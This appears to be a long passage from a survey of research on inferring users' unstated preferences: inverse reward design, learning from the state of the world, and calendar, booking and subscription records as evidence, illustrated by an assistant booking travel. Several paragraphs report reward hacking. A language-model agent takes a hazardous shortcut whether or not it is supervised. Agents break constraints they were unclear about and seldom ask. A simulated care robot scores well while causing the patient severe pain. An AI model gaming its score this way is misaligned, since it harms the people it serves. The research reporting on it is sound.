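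Active IRD cannot learn how much a feature matters from choices in the training setting if that feature, like lava, never appears there. Alice's first list included overnight flights, so the assistant could ask about them. But an assistant that asked Lena only about the evening flights she had pictured would never find out about the pickup.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this by having the program propose new situations. The designer sees what behavior the current reward function would produce in one situation, revises the function, and receives another. They tested this with 14 robotics experts on a simulated driving task. Reward functions revised using the program's choices led to fewer faults, such as collisions, than those revised using random situations or the ones that looked hardest. Even a nearly empty road could be a useful situation, and in one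 case two other cars were enough to cause a crash.

The equivalent for Lena is to show her a Thursday when the cheapest flight leaves at 16:40 and ask whether she would want it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests something similar for agreements that bind AI agents. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so before people sign, a drafting program could show them an unusable trip that meets every term.

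### Missing candidates and predictable mistakes

IRD can find the true reward only if that reward is among its candidates. If the Lavaland robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. An assistant that describes flights by fare, airline and number of stops has the same problem with the pickup, however many of Lena's requests it studies.

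More evidence can even make things worse. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a person whose wants included interactions between features. A program that assumed there were no interactions became confident but still chose badly. It did much better when it allowed for them, even though its questions used only simple weights. The candidates can therefore be more complex than the questions the user has to answer, but someone still has to put them in.

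He and Dragan also let the designer add a feature partway through. The program then reinterprets every earlier proxy with the new feature included. If Lena mentions the pickup today, her assistant should reconsider her old requests. The late flight she chose last Thursday may have been about the child, although it looked like a preference for evening travel.

IRD also inherits the Boltzmann formula's assumption that mistakes are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they would like to model systematic errors, which are probably the main kind in requests like Lena's. People are especially likely to leave out what they take for granted, so a pickup that happens every Thursday may be easier to omit than an unusual appointment.

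One way to reduce mistakes is to ask people for less at once. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward function for each situation and used IRD to combine them. This took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one function for all situations, and the shortfall from the best possible reward in new situations was 69.8% smaller. In the grid-world part of the study, though, participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so that part tested whether they could tune the numbers but not whether they would forget something.

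The approach suits an assistant because people already make requests one situation at a time. If Lena asks for "the cheapest" on Mondays and "the late one" on Thursdays, the assistant can treat both requests as evidence about the same underlying wants rather than as a contradiction. The difference between them suggests that something happens on Thursdays.

Sometimes the proxy fails even in the situations it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell, Brunskill and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object that IRD assumes the designer's function works nearly perfectly in training, which was not true in their test environments. For example, a traffic controller that maximizes average speed might learn to block the on-ramps. In their method, people compare the behavior the proxy produces with that of a safer existing policy, and their answers are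 used to learn a correction. The correction mostly lowers the score of the bad behavior and leaves the rest of the proxy unchanged. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, although these answers too were simulated.

### Language-model agents

Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies IRD's inference to assistants built on language models. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), IRD instead refers to a process in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot with it, and revises it after seeing the results. This process doesn't infer what the designer of a reward function wanted, and the function can still be a poor proxy for it. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm hard enough to cause severe pain.

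Worst-case planning has more obvious successors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies for the true reward function. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a language model produce several answers, subtracts a penalty from each answer's score for uncertainty about that score, and picks the answer with the highest result. Both methods make an agent more cautious about a flawed proxy, but neither uses the situations the proxy's designer had in mind to work out where the flaws are likely to be.

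Some evidence suggests that language-model agents need this kind of help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models from 2025 small grid puzzles with a visible score and a hidden score that reflected safety. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28.1 on the visible score but 13.4 on the hidden one. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents broke constraints more often when the instructions left those constraints unclear, and seldom asked for clarification.

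Understanding indirect language doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models building instructions with details missing. When the speaker relied on context to supply them, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the reading that context suggested in 89% to 98% of cases. But the pickup requires a model to notice that the request leaves a gap, which is different from filling the gap with the most likely reading.

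*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) is the closest recent relative of IRD, and its title states the central idea. It analyzes 100 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that emerged later. About 52% of the useful requirements that users added in those sessions could have been inferred from what was already in the session.

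## What the state of the world shows about past choices

Lena's calendar and bookings, like her request, are evidence of what she wants, because they partly result from choices she has already made. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed a method for robots based on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that when people have been acting in a place, it is already partly arranged to suit them, so a robot can learn something about what they want just by observing it.

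"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" uses the main example of a woman named Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, yet the vase is intact. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would have left it intact, so she was probably taking care not to break it, and the robot should do the same.

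A wish like this is easy to leave out of a request, as Lena did with the pickup, because the surroundings already satisfy it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, add that a chore is a request to change the house, and that most possible changes would be unwelcome.

### From the state back to the past

The robot did not see what Alice did. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), therefore considers every past that could have led to the room's current state and looks for the preferences Alice would have to hold for that state to be most probable.

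The program describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Each feature has a weight, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features. The program has to find the weights, written θ.

For any given weights, the program predicts Alice's behavior with the Boltzmann formula, applied at each step to the total reward she can expect from then on. Multiplying the probabilities of her steps, and of the room's responses to them, gives the probability of a whole past. The probability of the observed state is then a sum over all the pasts that end in it:

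P(state | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

Suppose Alice had three routes to her door, one straight through the vase and two around it, and each detour reduced her reward by one unit. With β at 1, if she doesn't mind breaking the vase, she goes straight through 58% of the time and takes each detour 21% of the time, so the probability of finding the vase intact is 42%. If breaking it would reduce her reward by 5 units, that probability is 99%. An intact vase is therefore about 2.3 times as likely if she cares about it, and the robot can work this out without knowing which detour she took.

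With many features, the program can't compare every possible set of weights. It starts with a guess and improves it step by step, using the gradient, written ∇, which shows how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases:

∇ ln P(state | θ) = Σ P(past | state, θ) × ∇ ln P(past | θ)

For each possible past, the program computes how to adjust the weights to make that past more probable. It then averages these adjustments, counting each past in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights. The formula follows from the earlier sum, because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Dividing by P(state | θ) turns the probability of each past into its share of the total.

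If actions have predictable results, the adjustment for one past is the features found along that past minus the features that a person with the current weights would produce on average. In the three-route example, a robot that starts by assuming Alice doesn't care expects 0.58 broken vases. Every past that fits the room has none, so the difference is −0.58 and the weight on broken vases goes down. Without a limit, the weight would keep falling forever, because a stronger aversion always makes an intact vase slightly more probable, so Shah and colleagues add a prior that favours small weights.

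The last step combines the inferred reward with the instruction:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts. The robot needs the instruction because the inferred reward usually ranks the current state highest, so a robot that followed only that reward would mostly do nothing.

RLSP also needs someone to supply the features and a model of how the environment works. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, but the model is hard to do without, because a robot that doesn't know how things change by themselves can't tell what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway.

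### Five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small simulated worlds against three other methods. One follows the specified reward literally. Another also penalises any change in the features from their starting values. The third, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than they would be if the robot had done nothing.

| World | Literal | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
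| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the room | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Batteries, whole task specified | Works | Works if the penalty is small | Works if the penalty is small | Works |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Far-away vase, Alice's start known | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
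| Far-away vase, Alice's start unknown | Fails | Works | Works | Works |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that penalises change steps on it immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since the position changes regardless of what Alice wants and so doesn't help explain the state.

In the apple world, the specified reward is zero, so the robot is given no task. It finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples, and picks more. The penalty methods can only discourage actions, so a robot using them never picks any.

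In the battery world, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two spare batteries, and one is left. In the harder version, the instruction covers only the purple door. RLSP still keeps the train running, while the penalty methods treat using up a battery as damage. But RLSP can't tell whether Alice wanted a running train or wanted to get rid of batteries, because either goal explains the state almost equally well. It infers some of both goals, which happens to do no harm here.

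RLSP fails when the vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's. If the robot knows that Alice started in the bottom-left corner, it finds no plausible past in which she would have gone near the vase. The weight on broken vases therefore stays close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase. Shah and colleagues then gave the robot a uniform prior, which treats every starting position as equally likely. In some of the possible pasts, Alice starts at the purple door, and her shortest route leads through the vase. The intact vase is then evidence that she avoided it, so the robot goes around it.

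The repair works partly by luck. If Alice really started in the corner, she never had a chance to break the vase, so the better-informed robot was right to learn nothing from finding it intact. But the robot then wrongly acted as if a weight near zero meant that she didn't care about the vase. Shah and colleagues also describe a version of RLSP that keeps a range of possible weights instead of one best set. That version could have revealed the robot's uncertainty about the vase, and a cautious planner like the one in inverse reward design could have taken that uncertainty into account. It was slower and noisier in early trials, so they did not pursue it.

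The uniform prior also weakened some inferences in the other worlds. For example, the apples might have been in the basket from the start, in which case Alice picked fewer. The robot still behaved correctly in all of these worlds.

RLSP also needs an estimate of how long Alice had been acting. If the robot assumed too short a time, it learned little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives a hundred steps is better evidence than one that survives ten. But it became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who has picked only two apples in a hundred steps can't want apples very much. In the battery world, the only past that fitted had Alice waiting until the 98th step to insert the battery, which hardly any set of wants would explain.

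When the length was wrong, the robot's performance fell towards that of the literal robot, but no lower. Shah and colleagues caution that this may be true only in gridworlds. In real life people make long plans, and a robot that sees only part of a plan might misjudge what they want.

### An untouched calendar slot

Suppose a conflicting invitation for Lena's 17:00 "pickup" slot arrives in 30% of weeks. She accepts 5% of these invitations if the slot matters to her, perhaps when someone else can do the pickup, and 50% if it doesn't. The assistant sees that she has booked nothing over the slot in the last twelve weeks.

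Each week, she books over the slot with probability 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% if it matters and 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% if it doesn't. The probability that the slot stays intact for twelve weeks is therefore 0.985¹² = 0.83 if it matters and 0.85¹² = 0.14 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 5.9 in favor of it mattering. This calculation adds up the probabilities of every possible past series of invitations and replies that leaves the slot intact.

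The 52 copies of "pickup" in a year's calendar counted only once, because Lena typed the entry once. Each week counts separately here because each invitation gave her a new choice. The weeks are not fully independent, though. If she refused several invitations because she dislikes after-work drinks, the true ratio is lower than 5.9.

If no competing invitation arrived, the slot would be intact whether or not it mattered, and the ratio would be 1. Lena would be in the same position as Alice with the far-away vase. An arrangement is evidence of what someone wants only to the extent that it could have been different. Many calendar entries probably stay in place because nothing competes with them. Some important ones may get fewer competing invitations because colleagues can see that Lena is busy or have learned not to ask.

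An assistant that can also read Lena's replies can do better than this average. She refuses an invitation 95% of the time if the slot matters and 50% of the time if it doesn't, so a refusal is 1.9 times as likely if the slot matters, and four refusals are about 13 times as likely. A single acceptance is 10 times as likely if the slot doesn't matter. The age of the entry matters too. If Lena created it three weeks ago, the three intact weeks favor the slot mattering by a ratio of only 1.6.

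The assistant had estimated a 69% chance that a child expects Lena. If the slot matters to her if and only if a child is waiting, the ratio of 5.9 raises this to 93%. But the intact weeks are only evidence that she protects the time, and don't show why, because she would guard the slot just as carefully if "pickup" were a weekly game of pickup basketball that she loved.

### What else she could have done

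An assistant needs to know which options a person had before it can judge whether an arrangement could have been different. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

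Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing from one set of options while a robot assumed they had a different set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tested, so the robot often acted as well as if it had known the true options. But the occasional losses were much larger when the robot both overlooked some of the person's real options and imagined a better one that the person didn't have. The person's choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, and the robot would infer the opposite of what the person wanted. A few very large losses raised the average for this kind of error to 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot imagined a better option but overlooked none of the real ones.

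Something similar could happen with Lena's hotel. Suppose her employer allowed her two hotels in Denver, both overpriced and far from the centre, and she chose the better one. The other then sold out. An assistant that compares her room with the rooms still available might find hers is the worst value in the city and conclude that she likes expensive, remote hotels.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few, since it makes a complete reversal less likely. But their option sets were mostly random. They also tried a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered one other route, which avoided the lava altogether, and this was enough to make its inference very poor.

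### A request and a state as two kinds of choice

Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational implicit choice, treats both requests and states of the world as choices. It needs a set of options and a "grounding function", which maps each option to courses of events that a reward function can score. For a request, the options are the sentences the person could have said, and the function maps each sentence to the courses of events that fit it. For a state, the options are the states the person could have brought about, and the function maps each state to the courses of events that lead to it.

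A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" shouldn't simply stand still. Standing still obeys the words, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. Similarly, a neat row of shoes by the front door is informative because someone could have left them in a heap.

RLSP calculates the probability of a state by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that lead to it. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those pasts and put the average into the Boltzmann formula, so a state doesn't become more probable just because there are more ways to reach it. In the three-route example, the probability of an intact vase if Alice doesn't mind breaking it falls from 42% to 27%, because the second detour no longer adds anything. The likelihood ratio in favour of her caring rises from 2.3 to about 3.7. The strength of the evidence from the vase therefore depends on a modelling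 choice that an assistant's users would never see.

Under the framework, an assistant can also combine a request with a state by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as with any independent evidence. If Lena pictured only evening flights, her request had a ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at 93%. If she was looking at the real Thursday list, her request was evidence of about 43 to 1 that she didn't mind missing the pickup. Combining that with the intact slot puts the probability that she minds at about 23%, compared with 5% from the request and the entry alone.

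But multiplying the ratios assumes that both choices reflect the same wants. The slot is evidence of how Lena treated the last twelve Thursdays, but her request is about the next one. If her sister is collecting the child this week, the pickup still matters in general and Lena still wants the cheapest flight. The 23% would then be a compromise between two facts that don't conflict. An assistant should estimate separately whether the slot usually matters and whether it matters this Thursday.

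### Reconstructing the past in larger worlds

RLSP considers every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which samples possible pasts instead. The algorithm works backwards from the observed state, estimating the action that led to it, then the state before that, and so on. It then simulates forwards from the reconstructed starting point, choosing actions according to its current reward function. It adjusts the reward function by the difference in features between the backward and forward runs. Suppose the vase is intact but the current reward function favors breaking it. The backward run contains an intact vase and the forward run a broken one, so the algorithm lowers the reward for breaking it.

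The program learns the features from data, so nobody has to write them by hand. It can't learn the whole reward function as freely, because a single state contains too little information. It might learn to reward only that exact state.

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies, giving it snapshots that included the speed of each joint. It learned to run from snapshots of a cheetah running forwards, scoring 4,591 with one snapshot and 6,917 with ten. The expert that produced the snapshots scored 13,236. Deep RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well from a single snapshot.

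A simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards any state that resembles the snapshot, sometimes did better than Deep RLSP. From one snapshot of a cheetah running backwards, it scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. But it scored only 6 out of 1,000 at balancing a pendulum, where Deep RLSP scored 303, and it could not reproduce the balancing cheetah. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single snapshot is already a very good specification of running. Reconstructing the past seems more useful when the result depends on effort that the snapshot doesn't directly show.

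The backward models were hard to train, and in the balancing and jumping tests the program looked back at most ten steps. Lindner and colleagues also mention two limitations that matter more for an assistant. First, a messy room doesn't show how tidy Bob would like it to be if he has been too busy to clean it, and Lena's unread emails don't show that she wants them unread. Second, the algorithm assumes that one person shaped the surroundings, but in real settings several people usually did. Lena's calendar may contain entries from her colleagues, her partner and the school, who each had to work around the others. Lindner and colleagues expect that this will require new algorithms.

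Some later work relies on a language model's general knowledge instead of simulating the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange household objects online, in spaces such as a pantry or a fridge. They then tested whether programs could put objects where a particular person would. The best program used a 2023 version of GPT-4, given the person's earlier arrangements and the current contents of the shelves, and matched the person's choice 59% of the time. An older kind of model, given only the current contents, matched it 37% of the time.

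Newer language models would probably do better, but part of the difficulty is that the same person may put peanut butter on different shelves on different days. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, from 2025, proposes four criteria that people use when placing objects: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Someone may put a jar on the nearest shelf only out of habit or convenience, and an assistant would then be wrong to treat its position as a firm requirement.

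### How people interpret traces

People make similar inferences from very little evidence. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 participants plans of rooms with several possible destinations and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged where the person who dropped the crumbs had been going and, if there was more than one door, which one they had used. The researchers compared these judgments with a model that, like RLSP, sums over possible pasts:

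P(crumbs | door, goal) = Σ P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone taking a given path would leave crumbs in that spot. RLSP has no such factor because its robot sees the whole state. Lena's assistant sees only the traces her actions happen to leave, so the crumb model fits the assistant's situation better in this respect.

Participants' average judgments correlated at 0.94 with the model and at 0.49 with a simple formula based on distances. The correlation with the model was 0.91 in a second experiment, where participants also saw which doors or destinations the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. People apparently combine a trace with what they know of someone's habits, as an assistant would combine its prior odds with a likelihood ratio. The correlation fell to 0.76 when a room had two piles of crumbs and participants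 judged whether one or two people had been there, so working out how many people shaped a scene seems to be harder.

These figures measure agreement between people and the model, not how often either was right. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also told participants that someone had been in the room and had walked straight to a destination, whereas an assistant has no comparable assurance about a calendar entry.

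The same reasoning applies when there is no trace. *What happened here?* reports that children can reconstruct actions from indirect evidence, and examines what they infer when such evidence is conspicuously missing. Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate the idea with upside-down cups. Lifting a cup full of rice and putting it back will probably leave some grains on the table, but lifting one that holds a few large rocks may leave nothing. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody moved the rice, but hardly any evidence about the rocks. Similarly, finding no refusals in Lena's email suggests that there were no invitations if she always declines by email, but it suggests very little if she usually declines in the corridor.

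Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review evidence that people tend to assume someone produced an orderly arrangement, but that this tendency can disappear or even reverse if gravity or another natural force could have produced it. Calendar software can similarly produce a regular pattern, because a recurring meeting reappears each week without anyone deciding to hold it.

People also treat two identical designs as better evidence of copying when the design is inefficient, since anyone might arrive at an efficient one independently. Lena's choices are similarly more informative when they inconvenience her. If she leaves an important meeting early to protect the 17:00 slot, that is much better evidence of a constraint than the slot being free on a quiet afternoon.

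Some traces are deliberate messages. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a small object that someone leaves on a seat to show the seat is taken. The object wouldn't stop anyone from sitting down, but people understand why it is there. Lena's entry on a shared calendar may work the same way, in which case she wrote it partly for her colleagues.

### Conflicts with the request and unrequested tasks

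Shah and colleagues worry that an inferred reward will usually favour keeping things as they are, while an instruction usually asks for a change. If Lena has spent the last twelve Thursday nights at home, an assistant might infer that she wants to be at home on Thursdays and treat every flight to Chicago as contrary to her wishes. The number λ determines how strongly the assistant resists a request to book one, but not which of her inferred wishes the request should replace.

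They also tried using the specified reward as the prior and updating it with the observed state. This performed about as well as adding the two rewards, but they doubt the reasoning behind it. People give instructions because they want something different from what they have already arranged, so an instruction is a poor first guess at what they wanted before.

Shah and colleagues suggest that it would be better to separate Alice's task, such as going to the black door, from the conditions she respected on the way, such as not breaking vases, and have the robot keep only the conditions. For Lena, the assistant would keep the pickup and drop the quiet evening at home. The researchers don't provide a method for this, but they suggest modelling several people, or one person with several goals, because the tasks would differ while the conditions stayed the same. An assistant could compare Lena's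 busy weeks, quiet weeks and holidays to see what she protected in all of them. The researchers also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her for more information.

Other wishes leave no record because nobody had to act on them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not arrange. Lena may depend on a late train from the airport that has always run when she needed it. She never booked it or put it in her calendar, so an assistant that inferred her wants only from her past arrangements would have no reason to check that the train still runs.

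Shah and colleagues are also unsure whether a robot should act on tasks that it has inferred. The apple-picking robot did what Alice wanted, but a robot with an assigned task might carry out an inferred one instead. Lena's hotel room suggests that she needs to get from Chicago to Denver on Friday, and an assistant might buy her a ticket when her employer has already bought one. In the gridworlds, overestimating how long Alice had been acting made RLSP worse at inferring tasks but had little effect on its inferences about what to avoid. If the same is true of calendars and bookings, an assistant has better grounds for using them to reject a flight than to make a booking that nobody requested.

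## What calendar entries, bookings and purchases are evidence of

A record is usually stronger evidence of what someone wants if it took money or effort to make, is recent, and was made by that person. People seldom pay for trips they don't intend to take, and they have had little time to change their minds about last week's plan. An entry that someone else made may reflect only what that other person wants. An assistant therefore shouldn't give equal weight to the "pickup" entry Lena typed in a few seconds, the nonrefundable Denver room she paid for, and the monthly gym charges she has let continue since she joined.

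| Record | Cost to make | Usual maker | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own calendar entry | A few seconds | The user | She wants to remember something at that time | It may be a reminder, an idea or another person's errand |
| Invitation | Nothing for the person invited | The organiser | Someone would like her to be there | She may never have read it |
| Recurring entry | A few seconds, once | The user or an organiser | A standing arrangement existed when the series began | Software goes on copying it after the arrangement ends |
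| Refundable booking | Little before the cancellation deadline | The user, a relative or an employer | She is considering the trip | It may be one of several options |
| Non-refundable booking | The full price | The user, a relative or an employer | She meant to go when she paid | It stays on file if she drops the plan |
| One-off purchase | The price | Anyone who uses the account | Somebody wanted the item once | It may be a gift |
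| Subscription | One decision to join | Whoever signed up | She wanted the service when she joined | Payments continue after she loses interest |

### Where the rule of thumb fails

"Pickup" is an exception, since it took almost no effort to type and may be the most important thing in Lena's week. The money or effort she put into a record shows what she would have lost by making it for no reason, but not how much depends on the arrangement.

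Bookings are harder to interpret, because people have little reason to cancel a non-refundable one when their plans change. Once the refund deadline has passed, a refundable booking that is still on file can therefore be better evidence of a trip than a non-refundable one. Suppose 95% of people who book a non-refundable room intend to go, compared with 75% of those who book a refundable one, and a fifth of those who intend to go in each group later drop the plan. If nobody cancels a non-refundable room, 76% of those bookings still correspond to a trip. Only 60% of the people who booked refundable rooms still plan to go, but if four-fifths of the others cancel before the deadline, 88% of the remaining refundable bookings correspond to a trip.

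A record's age matters only to the extent that the fact it records tends to change. A ten-year-old letter diagnosing coeliac disease is still good evidence, because the disease is lifelong. If Lena has such a letter but bought ordinary bread last week, she probably bought it for a guest.

Whose record the assistant should trust depends on the question. Lena knows best whether she wants to go to Denver, but the school decides when it closes. If she entered 17:00 as the closing time and an email from the school gives 16:45, the assistant should believe the school.

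A record can pass all three tests and still mislead. Suppose Lena spent $200 on a child's car seat last week and had it delivered to her sister's address, a week before her sister's baby was due. The purchase alone would seem to support the theory that "pickup" refers to a child, but the delivery suggests that the seat was for her sister's baby.

### How well calendars match what happens

In a field study, *The calendar as a sensor*, Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues (2010) found that a shared office calendar is a poor record of real events because its many reminders hide the genuine ones. They then tried to improve the calendar by combining it with data on people's locations and social networks. An assistant with similar access could check whether Lena attended the meetings on her calendar, but it would have to read much more about her.

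People use calendars for several purposes besides planning where to be. *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars*, which describes a system for predicting whether colleagues will be available at shared events, treats the calendar as a "surrogate memory" rather than a precise schedule of planned attendance. In *An Exploratory Study of Calendar Use* (2008), interviewees recorded phone calls they had to make and tasks that stayed on the calendar until they were done. Some added public events to recommend them to other people or start a conversation. If Lena's calendar has "jazz festival" at 19:00 on Thursday, she may just want to mention it to a friend, in which case the 19:30 flight would be fine.

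People in those interviews generally kept family events on the home calendar, but sometimes copied them to a work calendar if the events would affect working time. This suggests that "pickup" on Lena's work calendar would be better evidence of a demand on her own time than the same word on a kitchen calendar.

People sometimes add events to their calendars after they happen. In *A Field Study of On-Calendar Visualizations* (2017), participants saw their Fitbit data alongside their calendar events, and one began adding events as a log to help explain the data later. Such an entry may be more accurate than any plan, but it isn't evidence of an intention. If the software stores each entry's creation time, an assistant can pick out the entries added after the event.

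The fitness data also reminded participants of activities they had never put on their calendars. Such omissions are a different kind of inaccuracy, which an assistant can't correct by reading entries more carefully. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Lena has promised to do something at 15:00 on Friday, and she writes down 60% of her promises. Finding the slot empty lowers the chance to 9%. If she wrote down 95% of them, it would fall to about 1%. How much the assistant can infer from an empty slot therefore depends on how reliably Lena records her promises. It has to learn that from other sources, such as messages in which she agrees to things that she never adds to her calendar.

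Invitations need separate treatment because the person invited may have done nothing. Google's statistics on how organisations use their meeting rooms count everyone who didn't decline as an attendee, including people who never opened the invitation. To estimate how full a room actually was, Google uses detection hardware in the room. An unanswered invitation for 18:00 on Thursday is weak evidence that Lena plans to attend. An acceptance is better evidence, though people also skip meetings they have accepted.

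Calendars can also differ from people's preferences. *Rhythm of Work* (Sun, Mok and colleagues, 2023), a newer and much larger study, analysed 6.9 million meetings scheduled by 211,000 employees of one multinational company. It also surveyed 165 employees about when they liked to meet, and 101 of them let the researchers link their answers to their calendars. The meetings rarely fell at the times of day or on the days that people said they preferred. People sometimes came closer to their preferred times when they had organised the meeting themselves, which supports giving more weight to entries that users make themselves.

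The meetings are still binding despite the mismatch. If Lena has a meeting at 08:00 every Monday, the assistant should keep her free for it, but shouldn't conclude that she likes early starts and book her on a dawn flight on Tuesday. The preference study can't show how many of the meetings took place, so Lovett and colleagues' study, though older and smaller, remains more direct evidence of that.

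### Payments that continue after the interest has gone

A payment record is usually accurate about the payment, but it is much less reliable evidence that the payer still wants what they are paying for. Economists have measured the gap between what people pay for and what they still want.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. The clubs recorded each visit with a card swipe, so the researchers could compare members' contracts with their attendance. Members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. Eighty percent of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit.

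DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence, either about self-control or about how easy it will be to fit the gym in. They also interviewed 48 gym users at a shopping mall in California, who on average expected to go 9.5 times in the following month. Members of the New England clubs averaged 4.17 visits a month. The two samples were different people, so the comparison is rough, but average attendance in the clubs was below 4.75 in 23 of the 24 groups defined by club, age and sex.

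Monthly members were also slow to cancel, although they could do so in person or by sending a note. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. For a fifth of them, the gap was at least four months. These figures cover only people who cancelled, so they leave out anyone who had stopped going but was still paying when the study ended.

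The researchers warn that an observer who saw only the contracts, and assumed that members had predicted their own behavior correctly, would have concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week. An assistant could make the same mistake. If Lena also asks for a hotel in Chicago, an assistant that saw her gym payments might spend an extra $30 on a hotel with a gym, although she never visits the one she already pays for.

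Automatic payments make it hard to see when a customer last made a decision. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, got around this by looking at months in which a bank replaced a customer's payment card. The customer then usually has to give each service the new card details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. In records of about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services in the US, about 2% of the original subscribers left in a typical month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

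Einav and colleagues estimate that people's failure to cancel roughly doubles the sellers' revenue, taking the initial subscribers as given. In *Discussion*, a comment on the study, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain suggests asking whether a long-standing subscriber would sign up again if the subscription suddenly ended. For many, the answer is no. An assistant could ask itself the same question about Lena's gym.

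It could also roughly estimate how much evidence her payments provide. In one of the two models that Einav and colleagues fitted, subscribers think about a subscription only in some months and otherwise let it renew. The chance of thinking about it in a given month averaged 18%, ranging from about 4.5% for one service to 50% for another. At 18%, only about two of twelve monthly payments would reflect a decision to keep the subscription.

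Suppose that Lena lost interest in the gym for good six months ago. With an 18% chance of noticing each month, the probability that she would still be paying is 0.82⁶, or 30%. If everyone who still wants a gym keeps paying, her payments are 3.3 times as likely if she still wants it as if she doesn't. They are therefore modest evidence that she does. The evidence is weaker for services that people rarely think about. If the chance of noticing were 4.5% a month, the probability that she would still be paying would be 76%, and the ratio would be only 1.3.

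Her absence, unlike her payments, suggests that she has lost interest. If everyone who had lost interest would stay away for six months, but only one in ten people who still wanted a gym would, her absence favours lost interest by 10 to 1. If the assistant started with even odds and she pays an average amount of attention, the absence and the payments together give odds of about 3 to 1 that she has lost interest.

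These figures are only illustrative for a gym, because the ten services are anonymous and the categories that Einav and colleagues mention are entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. Their second model assumes that people notice every payment but find cancelling a nuisance, and it fits the data almost as well. Under that model, Lena knows she is still paying for the gym but hasn't got round to writing the note. Under either model, her monthly payments are weak evidence of her current plans. If her bank had sent her a new card in June and she had typed its number into the gym's website, that one action would be stronger evidence than all the automatic payments since.

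None of this means that the assistant should cancel the membership. Lena's partner may be the one who uses it.

### Records that concern other people

DellaVigna and Malmendier left 247 people with family memberships out of their study because they couldn't treat a shared membership as one person's choice. An assistant often has to work with shared accounts anyway. If three people live in Lena's home and one of them avoids gluten, the chance that it is Lena, judging by the groceries alone, is one in three. More months of receipts make it more certain that somebody avoids gluten, but they don't help identify the person. A receipt from a trip Lena took alone could help. The assistant doesn't need to know who it is for a dinner at home, since the meal has to suit everyone, but it matters for Lena's dinner in Chicago.

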